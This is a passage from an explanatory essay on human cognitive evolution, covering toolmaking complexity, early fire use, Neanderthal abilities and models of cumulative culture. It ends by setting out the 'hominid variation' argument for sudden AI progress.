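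They then estimated how many steps a toolmaker can manage without cumulative culture, using baselines from other primates, from people with no experience of working stone, and from random flaking. In the dissertation's counts, chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast crack nuts in two steps, one for the hammer and one for the anvil. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped probes for termite fishing in six steps: they fray the end of a stick, split it, separate the fibres, bite it to length, strip off the leaves and, when the brush gets ragged, pull it through a closed fist. The longest sequence from Moore and Perston's random flaking has five steps.

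The baselines in the 2024 paper range from one to six steps, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). The counts below for the oldest tools come from Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, and the other counts come from the university.

| Period | Steps per toolmaking sequence |
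| --- | --- |
| Baselines without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

(Scientific American gives a top count of 19, for a blade from Finland about 10,000 years old.)

Paige and Perreault date the start of cumulative culture to about 600,000 years ago, near the beginning of the Middle Pleistocene, because that is when toolmaking sequences first become significantly longer than the baselines and the number of steps begins to rise quickly. A rapid rise is expected once people can add to and combine older methods. Genetic dating places the split between the Neanderthal and modern human lines at about that time or a little later, so both may have inherited the ability from their common ancestor.

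The date when hominins passed the baselines is uncertain. In the dissertation, Paige concluded that they had done so by 1.8 million years ago, because tools from Nyabusosi in Uganda took seven steps to make, one more than the termite probe. If one extra step is not enough, the threshold falls at 600,000 years ago instead.

There are also far more recent sites than old ones. The dissertation has 12 sequences from before about 770,000 years ago and 44 from after. Even if toolmaking had never changed, the longest sequence would have had a 79 percent chance of falling in the recent group, because that group contains 44 of the 56 sequences. Paige estimated that the growth in complexity sped up sometime between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago. When he allowed for errors in dating and counting, and reduced the number of recent sites to match the density of the old ones, the range widened to between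 the present and 3.39 million years ago, though the most likely dates were still in the last million years.

In the dissertation, the median number of steps in a sequence also rose, from five before 800,000 years ago to ten between 770,000 and 12,000 years ago. The median is less sensitive than the highest count to the number of sites, so the evidence that the number of steps really increased is much stronger than the evidence for when it increased.

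The number of steps in making a tool is a poor guide to what an individual could do. Modern humans made tools with 7 to 15 steps during the ice age and 6 to 19 steps after it, though they remained the same species. The longest sequences come from societies with specialist craftsmen and apprentices. If 12,000 years of practice and better teaching can add several steps, some of the earlier increase may have happened the same way. Hominins who made simple tools may therefore have been able to learn to make complicated ones.

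### Prepared cores, handles and spears

Some of the clearest evidence of planning comes from stone cores that toolmakers shaped in advance. In the Levallois method, the maker trims the core all round until one last blow will release a flake of the intended size and shape. Most of the early work produces nothing useful, so the maker must have had the final flake in mind. According to Key, toolmakers in South Africa were making planned large flakes about 900,000 years ago, and toolmakers in South Africa and Kenya were using the true Levallois method from 320,000 to 280,000 years ago.

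Some tools combine the older handaxe with the newer prepared-core method. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes handaxes from Jaljulia in Israel from which the makers struck a single planned flake. The paper interprets them as a sign of cumulative culture, with the caveat that research teams disagree about what counts as a prepared core. Moore and Perston also produced simple cores of this type by accident through random flaking, so the elaborate versions, with a carefully trimmed striking edge, are safer evidence.

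Hafting, or fixing a stone to a handle, requires the maker to prepare a point, a shaft and something to bind them, none of which is much use alone. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that the gluing in particular is very hard to learn just by watching. Handles and glue seldom survive, so archaeologists usually infer hafting from wear at the base of a stone point, and occasionally from tar. One known glue is birch tar, which people have to make by heating bark. Davis and colleagues treat the spread of Levallois points from Africa to Eurasia as strong evidence that hafting was common by about 200,000 years ago. The step counts mostly leave out hafting, because nearly all of the 33 steps concern the stone alone.

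The main evidence for hunting comes from marks on animal bones. If a stone tool's cut marks lie beneath a carnivore's tooth marks, or on the parts of a carcass that carnivores eat first, hominins probably reached the animal early. Key sees increasing signs of early access to medium and large animals during the handaxe period, though researchers dispute whether meat became a larger part of the diet. Hominins could have gained early access by hunting or by chasing lions off a kill. Spears are stronger evidence of hunting, and the oldest date from around 400,000 years ago.

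### Fire at Barnham

Hominins could have used fire long before they could light one. The usual account has three stages: taking advantage of natural fires, keeping a fire alive, and making one. Archaeologists have trouble telling these stages apart because lightning also burns the ground. At Chesowanja in Kenya, stone tools about 1.5 million years old were found with lumps of baked clay, but *The discovery of fire by humans* points out that a nearby natural fire could have baked the clay.

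Barnham is a disused clay pit in Suffolk. More than 400,000 years ago it held a pond in a wooded hollow, and in the old soil at its edge Davis and colleagues found a patch of reddened clay measuring about 55 by 30 centimetres. To rule out a wildfire, they tested it in four ways:

- Thin slices under a microscope showed that the red mineral, haematite, had formed on the spot through heating.
- Infrared measurements indicated that parts of the soil had been hotter than 750 °C.
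- The clay's magnetic properties pointed to repeated short fires. In the laboratory, the closest match came after 12 or more heatings of four hours each, though the team does not claim to know the real number.
- Chemical residues matched wood burning in one place. Residues in the unheated soil tracked wildfires across the region, and those in the red patch did not.

About three quarters of the stone artefacts near the patch had been heated, including four cracked handaxes. Together, these results are strong evidence of a hearth.

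The separate claim that someone lit the fire depends on two small pieces of iron pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck against flint. People all over the world have used pyrite to start fires, but it is very rare around Barnham. Davis and colleagues cite counts of more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region, none of them pyrite, and conclude that somebody carried the pieces in from elsewhere.

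Both pieces of pyrite were found outside the hearth. One came from the same soil about 45 metres away, among heated flints, and the other from the soil's surface, where it may have moved. Both have turned completely into rust-like minerals. Pyrite decays in damp air, so the gravels may once have contained some that has since disappeared. Fire-making is still the best explanation for why a rare mineral that makes sparks turned up twice at a site with repeated fires, but it is less certain than the hearth.

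The University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025) attributes the fires at Barnham to some of the earliest Neanderthals. The previous earliest evidence came from France. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* (Sorensen, Claude and Soressi, 2018) describes marks on Neanderthal handaxes about 50,000 years old that resembled those left by striking pyrite. *Use it or lose it* (November 2025) objects that the handaxes carry no trace of pyrite, that the researchers did not properly examine other causes of the marks, and that the person who made the experimental marks knew the purpose of the test. The first objection is the weakest, since pyrite residue rarely survives. Some archaeologists think that later Neanderthals in France depended on wildfires for their fire. The evidence from Barnham does not refute this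 view, because one population can lose a skill that another had.

Fire use may also be much older than the visible record. In *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022) used spectroscopy to detect heating at the site, in Israel, which has no visible signs of fire. The same test may reveal fire at other sites that seem to lack it.

### The dispute over Neanderthals

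Neanderthals left the richest remains of any intermediate lineage, but researchers still disagree about whether they differed mentally from modern humans at all. Peeters and Zwart describe a review that credited Neanderthals with language, planning, cooperative hunting and care for the sick, and found that modern humans had only one clear advantage, which was making beads. Other researchers later reported pierced and coloured seashells from Neanderthal times in Spain.

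Those shells date from at least 115,000 years ago, well before modern humans settled in western Europe, so Neanderthals almost certainly handled them. The holes may be natural, but somebody chose the shells and used pigment. Red marks in three Spanish caves are weaker evidence. In 2018 a team dated the mineral crusts on top of the marks to more than 64,000 years ago, which would make Neanderthals the painters, but critics argue that water can wash uranium out of such crusts and make them look too old. Pendants from the Grotte du Renne in France come from a layer with Neanderthal remains, but they may have slipped down from a modern human layer above it.

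Burial is difficult to prove because a body can end up in a hollow by accident. At La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France, a nearly complete Neanderthal lay in a pit. A team that re-excavated the site concluded in 2013 that somebody had dug the pit and covered the body quickly, since the bones were less weathered than animal bones nearby. Sceptics replied that the pit could be natural. Neanderthal skeletons are complete often enough that most archaeologists accept that some were buried. The evidence for rituals is weaker. The famous "flower burial" at Shanidar Cave in Iraq was inferred from clumps of pollen around a skeleton, but burrowing bees may have brought the pollen in.

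Anatomy and genes make it likely that Neanderthals communicated with complex sounds, but they do not show whether Neanderthals had sentences. A Neanderthal from Kebara in Israel had a hyoid, the small bone that anchors the tongue, much like a modern human's. Reconstructions of Neanderthal ears suggest that they heard best in the same range of frequencies as modern humans, which includes the sounds of speech. Neanderthals also shared both of the changes in the protein FOXP2 that separate humans from chimpanzees, and people with a damaged copy of the gene for this protein have trouble speaking.

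Their tools show no clear difference either. Paige compared six toolmaking sequences of Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, which had 9 to 13 steps (median 10.5), with 11 from ice-age modern humans, which had 7 to 15 (median 10). With so few sequences, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. He also compared how many kinds of tool and core each site contained. The median was 6.5 for the extinct groups' 18 sites and 8 for modern humans' 104. Paige calls this difference not significant, but he reports a P value of 0.02, which most researchers would count as significant. Modern humans may have had slightly more varied toolkits, though their sites also cover many more environments.

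The best-developed theory of a remaining difference between Neanderthals and modern humans concerns working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind while using them. In *Cognitive Archeology and the Attentional System*, Bruner (2023) describes Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge's proposal that working memory improved in modern humans some time after 100,000 years ago. On their account, Neanderthals relied on expert skills practised until they were nearly automatic, like those of a master craftsman, while modern humans were better at coping with new situations.

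This theory would explain how Neanderthals could equal modern humans in stone-working and still differ from them. But it is hard to test, because a Levallois point looks the same whether its maker was reasoning or following a routine. Bruner warns that extinct humans may have had combinations of mental abilities that no living person has. In that case, a single scale from ape to human could misrepresent them, even if each of their abilities fell between an ape's and a modern human's.

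### TKTL1 and NOVA1

Geneticists can also study Neanderthals' abilities through their genomes. Only a small number of proteins differ between Neanderthals and nearly all living people. To see what a difference does, they can put the older version of a gene into cells or animals.

One candidate is the gene TKTL1, whose protein differs by a single amino acid between modern humans and Neanderthals. In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and their colleagues put both versions into the developing brains of mice. The modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, stem cells that produce many of the neurons in the brain's outer layer, but the Neanderthal version did not. The team also grew organoids, pea-sized pieces of brain-like tissue, from human stem cells. Organoids with the Neanderthal version had fewer basal radial glia and made fewer neurons. The team concluded that modern humans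 probably produced more neurons in the frontal part of the brain than Neanderthals did.

Critics including Alysson Muotri replied in 2023 that some living people carry the older version of the gene. Pinson's team answered that it had known about these rare carriers, who have no obvious symptoms, and that the effect on the adult brain was a separate question. But that effect is what matters most for judging Neanderthals' abilities, and the carriers give reason to doubt that this one change had a large effect.

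Muotri had led the work on the other gene, NOVA1, which helps control how cells edit the messages from many other genes. In 2021 his team reported that organoids with the Neanderthal version were smaller and had rougher surfaces, and that their cells formed connections differently. Geneticists in Leipzig objected that the gene editing might have deleted one copy of NOVA1 in some of the cells, and that this damage, rather than the Neanderthal version, could have caused the effects. Muotri's team rejected the objection.

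A separate group at Rockefeller University did the reverse experiment in 2025 by giving mice the modern human version. The mice developed normally but called differently, both as pups separated from their mothers and as adult males courting females. This experiment avoids the problem with the organoids, but mouse calls are very different from speech. The group also found the modern version in all but six of about 650,000 people, but nobody has examined those six for any difference in language.

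The experiments show that single genetic changes can affect developing brain tissue or behaviour in the laboratory. They cannot establish how well a Neanderthal planned, remembered or spoke, because such abilities depend on very many genes, and the effect of one change in a mouse reveals little about their combined effect.

### A revolution or a slow assembly

For much of the twentieth century, archaeologists believed that modern behaviour arrived all at once. In Europe, carved figures, beads, cave paintings and finely made bone tools appear within a few thousand years of the first large modern human settlements, about 45,000 years ago. Since people with modern-looking skeletons had existed for much longer, the archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago had reorganised the brain, perhaps making full language possible. If he was right, the last advance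 in human abilities was sudden, and that part of the gap between apes and humans would remain even if our extinct relatives had survived.

In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied that the same behaviours had appeared in Africa one by one over more than 200,000 years. Later finds have strengthened their case. People at Olorgesailie in Kenya used pigments and obtained obsidian from tens of kilometres away about 300,000 years ago. Shell beads from Morocco are at least about 142,000 years old, and people at Blombos Cave in South Africa were engraving patterns on ochre by at least 75,000 years ago. Some items on the old list of modern behaviours are far older than modern humans, such as barbed bone points, which Key dates to 800,000 years ago.

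The European record looks abrupt because the newcomers brought what their ancestors had developed elsewhere. An archaeologist who dug only in Europe would mistake this migration for an invention.

A further difficulty for the genetic version of the theory is that all living people have the same capacity for language and art, although the ancestors of some southern African peoples separated from those of everyone else well over 100,000 years ago. A mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread through all these populations. It is simpler to suppose that their common ancestors already had the capacity.

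The African record is uneven too. Southern Africa's Still Bay points, which Key dates to between 77,000 and 70,000 years ago, were some of the finest stone points of their time, but the style then vanished. Beads and engravings also appear and disappear. Brains cannot have improved and worsened that quickly, so these changes more likely reflect population size, contact between populations and local needs. After 50,000 years ago such objects became common and stayed common, but individuals' abilities need not have changed.

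### *Homo naledi*

The extinct hominin *Homo naledi* had a brain little more than a third the size of a modern human's. In 2023 Lee Berger and his colleagues claimed that it buried its dead deep in South Africa's Rising Star cave system, scratched patterns on the walls and used fire for light. If they are right, such behaviour does not need a large brain, and brain volume is an even worse guide to ability than it already seems.

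Critics found the evidence far too weak. To demonstrate burial, Berger's team had to show that somebody dug a hole and filled it in. Other researchers argued that the bones could have settled into natural hollows, and a reanalysis of the soil chemistry found no clear difference between the supposed graves and the ground around them. Nobody has dated the scratches, which may be natural. Nobody has linked the charcoal in the caves to *H. naledi* either, and it may have come from lights carried by modern visitors. The team published an expanded case for burial in 2025, but the dispute continued. According to Key's October 2026 review, no material culture is currently associated with the species.

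It is still unclear how so many bodies reached such a remote chamber, and deliberate disposal of the dead remains possible. That would be remarkable behaviour, but it would require less ability than burying the dead, making art and using fire for light combined.

### Abilities that leave nothing behind

The archaeological record includes intermediate stages in stone-working, fire use, weapons and probably hunting. In these areas, extinct hominins with brains of various sizes went well beyond chimpanzees but stayed well short of modern societies. Beads, engraved patterns and pictures came much later. Nearly all the secure examples are less than 150,000 years old, and modern humans made most of them.

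Grammar may be the most important ability of all, but it leaves no direct trace before writing. Some researchers have looked for signs of it in toolmaking, because making a handaxe, like forming a sentence, involves parts within parts: the maker pauses in shaping one side to prepare an edge, then goes back to the side. Mahaney (2014) set out to test whether the kind of rules linguists use for sentences also describe the steps in making a handaxe better than simpler rules do. Even a clear success would be hard to interpret, because a hominin could have organised its actions this way without having grammar. Howard-Spink, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Nonadjacent dependencies and sequential structure of chimpanzee action*, found that chimpanzees, which have no grammar, also seem to arrange short routines of two to eight actions into longer sequences when they use tools.

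Teaching provides a better argument for language, though still an indirect one. Hafting and late handaxes are so hard to learn by watching that their makers probably explained the techniques to one another. The cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that language may have been necessary for such technology or may have evolved along with it. But a teacher can convey a lot with pointing, demonstration and a few words. We can't tell from tools whether their makers' language had subordinate clauses, or whether grammar arose in stages.

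Treating a lack of remains as a lack of ability always makes extinct hominins look simpler than they were. Mesoudi suggests that hominins may have made ropes, nets and wooden structures more than 600,000 years ago that left no trace. Among recent hunter-gatherers, practical tools are more likely than other belongings to contain parts that last, so a people with songs, tattoos and feather headdresses could leave behind only scrapers.

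The losses also make progress look more sudden, because a behaviour enters the record only when it leaves durable traces in ground that preserves them. In 2022 Paige wrote that the oldest wooden spears came from waterlogged sites in northern Europe, and that sites of that kind and age probably did not exist in warmer regions. But the following year archaeologists working at Kalambo Falls in Zambia described two logs that someone had notched to fit together about 476,000 years ago. Until then, hardly anyone had imagined that hominins built with timber that early.

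## How gradual change in ability could have abrupt effects

If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals had survived, they might still never have farmed, built a city or numbered more than a few hundred thousand each. Extinction therefore may not explain the whole apparent gap, because these species could have had abilities between those of apes and modern humans while their effects on the world remained much closer to those of apes.

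This is plausible only if small differences in ability can produce very large differences in effect. The main candidate mechanism is cumulative culture, which some writers on AI also use to explain human success. If members of one species learn from each other slightly better than their relatives do, they might keep their discoveries and add to them, while the relatives keep losing theirs.

### Apes and young children on the same tests

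Young children are not much better than chimpanzees at many practical problems. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, and had grown up around people. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, and six were social. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for each group of tasks and for some individual tasks.

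| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
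| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

If humans simply had more of every mental ability, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these skills to acquire most of what makes adults so different from apes.

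Much of the social difference comes from one task. The social score is the average of three groups of tasks, and one group consists only of copying a solution, which each participant had just three attempts at. Without this task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. The physical scores may also understate the difference between the species. Participants could get some answers right by guessing in 90 percent of the physical tasks but in only a third of the social ones, so guessing raised weak performers' physical scores more than their social scores.

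The children also did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledge that humans may be better at reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

Apes may also fail a social test because they don't care about it. In *(No) Empathy for the Monkey*, a review of earlier work by Michael Tomasello, de Saint-Laurent (2015) asks whether apes could cooperate with experimenters but don't want to. Tomasello also worked on the 2007 study, in which Herrmann and colleagues checked for nervousness and found that the apes approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did. Fear is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the apes may still have had no interest in copying a human.

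De Saint-Laurent adds that if humans share all but one of their mental traits with some other species, that species is more likely to be an extinct relative than a living ape. Tests on living species cannot show when the human skill at copying arose. Herrmann and colleagues guess that the crucial changes came after *Homo erectus*, partly because the brains of young *H. erectus* seem to have grown more like a chimpanzee's. If they are right, a surviving *H. erectus* might have made good handaxes and still scored closer to the apes on the social tasks.

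### A difference of kind or of degree

Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), arguing that only humans can reason about the relations between things independently of how those things look.

A matching task illustrates this ability. An animal sees two identical shapes and must choose between another pair of identical shapes and a pair of different ones. Neither choice contains the original shape, so the animal can match only the relation "same". Penn and his colleagues thought that lacking this ability could explain why other animals fall short in language, understanding causes and working out what others think.

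Some animals do pass such tests. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) cites crows that succeed at matching relations and chimpanzees that succeed after learning to use tokens for "same" and "different". Children under four also tend to fail unless someone gives them a word for the relation. Penn and his colleagues answered this kind of evidence by arguing that an animal may be matching how varied each pair looks. Two identical shapes contain no variety, whatever the shapes are, so the animal could choose correctly without any concept of sameness. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the claim of a difference in kind hard to refute, because almost any success on a visual test could have a simpler explanation.

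Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that the human brain can store more information and pass it more quickly between memory, attention and learning, and that no special human faculty is needed to explain the gap. They cite a task in which subjects pick the odd one out of three objects. Monkeys took 3,508 attempts to reach 90 percent accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208, but children aged three to five took about 203. In a game of matching pairs of cards, chimpanzees and macaques struggled to keep track of even four cards, while people managed twelve.

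They argue that a small increase in memory can change what an animal is able to learn. For example, someone who can hold only three letters of the sequence "abbabbabb" in mind never sees the pattern repeat, but someone who can hold all nine can replace them with the rule "repeat abb three times" and use it to continue the sequence.

Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a computer model that searched for the shortest rule that would produce each possible sequence. For very short sequences, the rule was never shorter than the sequence itself. Rules became useful only when the model could hold more than four or five items. A species whose memory grew slowly past that point would find patterns that its ancestors could not have found. Cantlon says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* that "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind".

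The obvious difficulty for this theory is that children and chimpanzees perform equally well on physical tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that many of those tasks were too easy to test the limits of anyone's capacity. They also suggest that copying is harder than solving a problem alone because the learner has to keep up with the demonstrator, but they acknowledge that researchers have rarely compared how quickly different species learn by copying and by working alone.

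The theory also risks becoming circular. Unless someone has measured an ape's capacity separately, one can explain any failure by saying that the test needed more capacity than the ape had. People also have language and usually get instructions in these experiments, both of which help them remember. They still beat baboons on a memory task that is hard to put into words, but by a smaller margin. People could repeat sequences of up to six locations, compared with three or four for the baboons.

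Neither theory requires a sudden change in the brain. An ability that looks different in kind today could have appeared when some gradually growing capacity became large enough. If so, *H. erectus* could have had a memory halfway between that of chimpanzees and that of modern humans and still have been unable to learn grammar or arithmetic.

### A threshold in cumulative culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich found another threshold, which depends on a population as well as on individual minds. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), he modelled people who learn a difficult skill, such as making a fishing net. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most of the copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average skill changes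 in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Here N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The symbol α measures how far the most common result of copying falls short of the original, and β measures how widely the results vary. A skill that is hard to copy has a large α. Henrich modeled the results of copying with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which is the source of the constant 0.577.

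The formula compares a gain with a loss. In a group of N people, the best person is on average β ln N better than the typical person, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody exceptional. The average learner then falls short of that best person by α − 0.577β. (This is a little less than α because the curve has a long tail on the skilful side.) Skill improves over the generations if the best person's lead is larger than the loss from copying, which happens when N is greater than

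e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 616 learners. If α is eight times β, it is about 1,674. A population of 1,000 learners would therefore get better at the easier skill by 0.48β per generation and worse at the harder one by 0.52β.

A small difference in individual ability can have the same result. Suppose two species each have 1,000 learners, and α is 7.6 times β in the first and 7.4 times β in the second, so that the amount of skill lost in copying is less than 3 percent smaller in the second. Average skill would fall by 0.12β per generation in the first species and rise by 0.08β in the second. After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, the averages would be 80β apart. Real skills would not keep changing at a constant rate for so long, because people who lose a hard technique fall back on an easier one, and improved techniques are usually harder to copy. But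 only one species would be building up knowledge, even though a psychologist would find it almost impossible to tell their members apart by testing them.

Crossing the threshold would have little immediate effect, because skill grows very slowly just above it. Each tenfold increase in the number of learners adds only 2.3β per generation. Faster growth needs feedback, in which better tools feed more people, who then make better tools. *Greater than the sum of its parts* includes this feedback in a model of separate populations that exchange and combine inventions, and finds that small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of cultural traits. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* models accumulation in a fully connected network and finds that culture grows only with the logarithm of population. How abrupt the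 change is therefore depends on each model's assumptions about population growth and invention.

### Tasmania and the critics of the model

Henrich developed his model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites but none from the last 3,500 years.

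About 4,000 people lived on Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that any one skill had a pool of 800 to 1,000 learners, since men and women did different work. That would be too few to maintain a skill with a threshold of 1,674 learners but enough to improve one with a threshold of 616, and Tasmanian stone tools did improve slightly. If he is right, a population can lose technology without any change in its members' intelligence.

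The Tasmanian case is weaker than it first appears. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one only took breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, which are harder to make. Henrich himself allows that some of the other items he lists as lost may never have existed on the island.

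Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. If they learn only from their parents, or always copy what most people do, the link between population size and skill disappears. People can also make up for a shortage of gifted teachers by practising more. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population size matters much less if a technology's complexity is defined by how heavily its parts depend on each other instead of by how hard it is to copy.

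In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the threshold stays the same. It disappears only if nobody ever learns from a more successful person, and studies of foragers show that some people do. This answers that criticism well, but Henrich and colleagues left the doubts about Tasmania for another paper.

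The evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two found the expected link with population, both among peoples who produced their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports such a link among 40 groups of farmers and herders. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does. The findings on hunter-gatherers matter here because every extinct hominin lived by foraging.

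Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted the wrong people, because the model depends on how many people share information. A small band that trades and marries with its neighbours may belong to a network of thousands. They are right about what the model requires, but nobody can measure the size of such a network for *H. erectus*, so their correction makes the theory much harder to test on extinct species.

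Laboratory experiments give clearer support for the basic mechanism. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020) lists five experiments in which larger groups did better. In one, groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the tools were less likely to get worse in the larger groups.

One exception is *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), in which people made paper planes and the smallest groups improved most. Derex and Mesoudi point out that participants in the larger groups had to watch several people for a fixed time each, in random order, and could not choose the best one to learn from. Even the experiments in which larger groups did better used tiny groups, so they cannot show whether extinct hominins faced thresholds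 of hundreds or thousands of learners.

How groups are connected probably matters too. Derex and Mesoudi describe models in which groups do best when they are separate enough to develop different ideas but meet often enough to combine them. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* describes early modern humans as living this way, in many African populations that separated and came back into contact. Some Neanderthal groups, such as those in the Altai Mountains, seem to have been much more isolated.

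Henrich's formula may well be too simple, but the general argument requires only that people lose some knowledge when they copy and gain some when they invent. A slight improvement in copying or inventing can then determine whether knowledge accumulates.

### Population and energy use since *Homo erectus*

Henrich suggests that group size and contact between groups, rather than brains, may explain the differences between Neanderthal and modern human technology. *On the antiquity of language* cites an estimate that Europe's Neanderthals were about a tenth as numerous as the modern humans who followed them. In Henrich's model, if α is eight times β, a pool of 500 learners loses 1.2β of skill per generation, while a pool of 5,000 gains 1.1β. Two populations with identical minds could therefore have had very different technological histories. Counts of the steps needed to make stone tools show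 no such contrast between Neanderthals and ice-age modern humans, although stone-working may have been easy enough for both populations to maintain.

The table below compares population and energy use over a much longer period. The first figure comes from a 2010 study of human DNA by Chad Huff and colleagues, who estimated how many of our ancestors were breeding about 1.2 million years ago, when *H. erectus* was alive. The total population may have been about three times as large. The energy figures include food and fuel, and most come from rough estimates in the geographer Earl Cook's *The Flow of Energy in an Industrial Society* (1971).

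| Population | Years ago | People | Energy per person (kilocalories a day) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human ancestors at the time of *H. erectus* | 1.2 million | 18,500 breeding adults | 2,000 without fire |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 | 5,000 to 70,000 | 5,000 |
| Early *H. sapiens* | over 100,000 | roughly 10,000 to 20,000 breeding adults | 5,000 |
| *H. sapiens* at the end of the ice age | 12,000 | 1 to 10 million | 5,000 |
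| *H. sapiens*, mostly farmers | 2,000 | 170 to 400 million | 12,000 to 26,000 |
| *H. sapiens* today | – | over 8 billion | about 50,000 |

All the early numbers are uncertain, but the differences further down the table are far larger than any likely error. Brain volume rose by about half between later *H. erectus* and ice-age modern humans, yet for most of that time every hominin population remained small. Neanderthals were probably rarer than wild chimpanzees are now, which conservationists estimate at 170,000 to 300,000. An observer comparing only their numbers would have had no reason to think Neanderthals were more intelligent than chimpanzees.

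Almost all the growth in human effects on the world came later, within a single species. *H. sapiens* spent roughly the first 96 percent of its existence without farming. If five million people were alive 12,000 years ago, total human energy use has since risen about 16,000-fold, while average brain volume has fallen slightly.

Foragers settled Australia and the Americas, and they probably helped to exterminate many large animals and the other hominins. But their numbers and energy use gave little sign of what their descendants would do.

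People began farming independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, although the ancestors of New Guineans and Near Easterners had lived apart for some 50,000 years. This makes it hard to explain farming by a mutation that invisibly improved the brain just before farming began, as it is hard to explain language and art by a late mutation. The common ancestors of New Guineans and Near Easterners could probably already have learned to farm. A warmer and steadier climate, larger populations and accumulated knowledge of plants later made farming worthwhile.

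It is harder to say whether Neanderthals could have done the same. The last warm period before the present one began about 130,000 years ago and lasted some 15,000 years. Neither Neanderthals nor *H. sapiens* took up farming during it.

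## The argument from human evolution to sudden AI progress

Some writers on AI use human evolution to predict the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff could last years or days. An apelike ancestor gave rise to a species that builds nuclear reactors and has landed on the Moon. This happened quickly by the standards of evolution, and without much change to the design of the brain. These writers argue that if a modest change to a brain could bring such gains, a modest change to an AI system might too.

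The argument's best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His 2008 blog post *Surprised by Brains* describes two imaginary observers who have watched the history of life but have never seen an intelligent species. One of them sees nothing in the record so far to suggest that brains will ever matter much.

### The premises

The name "hominid variation" for this argument comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by a research group that studies the future of AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a person can.) Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

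1. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently. Their lines split about 6.5 million years ago, so they have been apart for less than 0.2 percent of the history of life.
2. Their brains have much the same design.
3. Their achievements differ enormously.
4. A small improvement in design can therefore bring a huge gain.
5. AI development is enough like evolution for the same thing to happen there.

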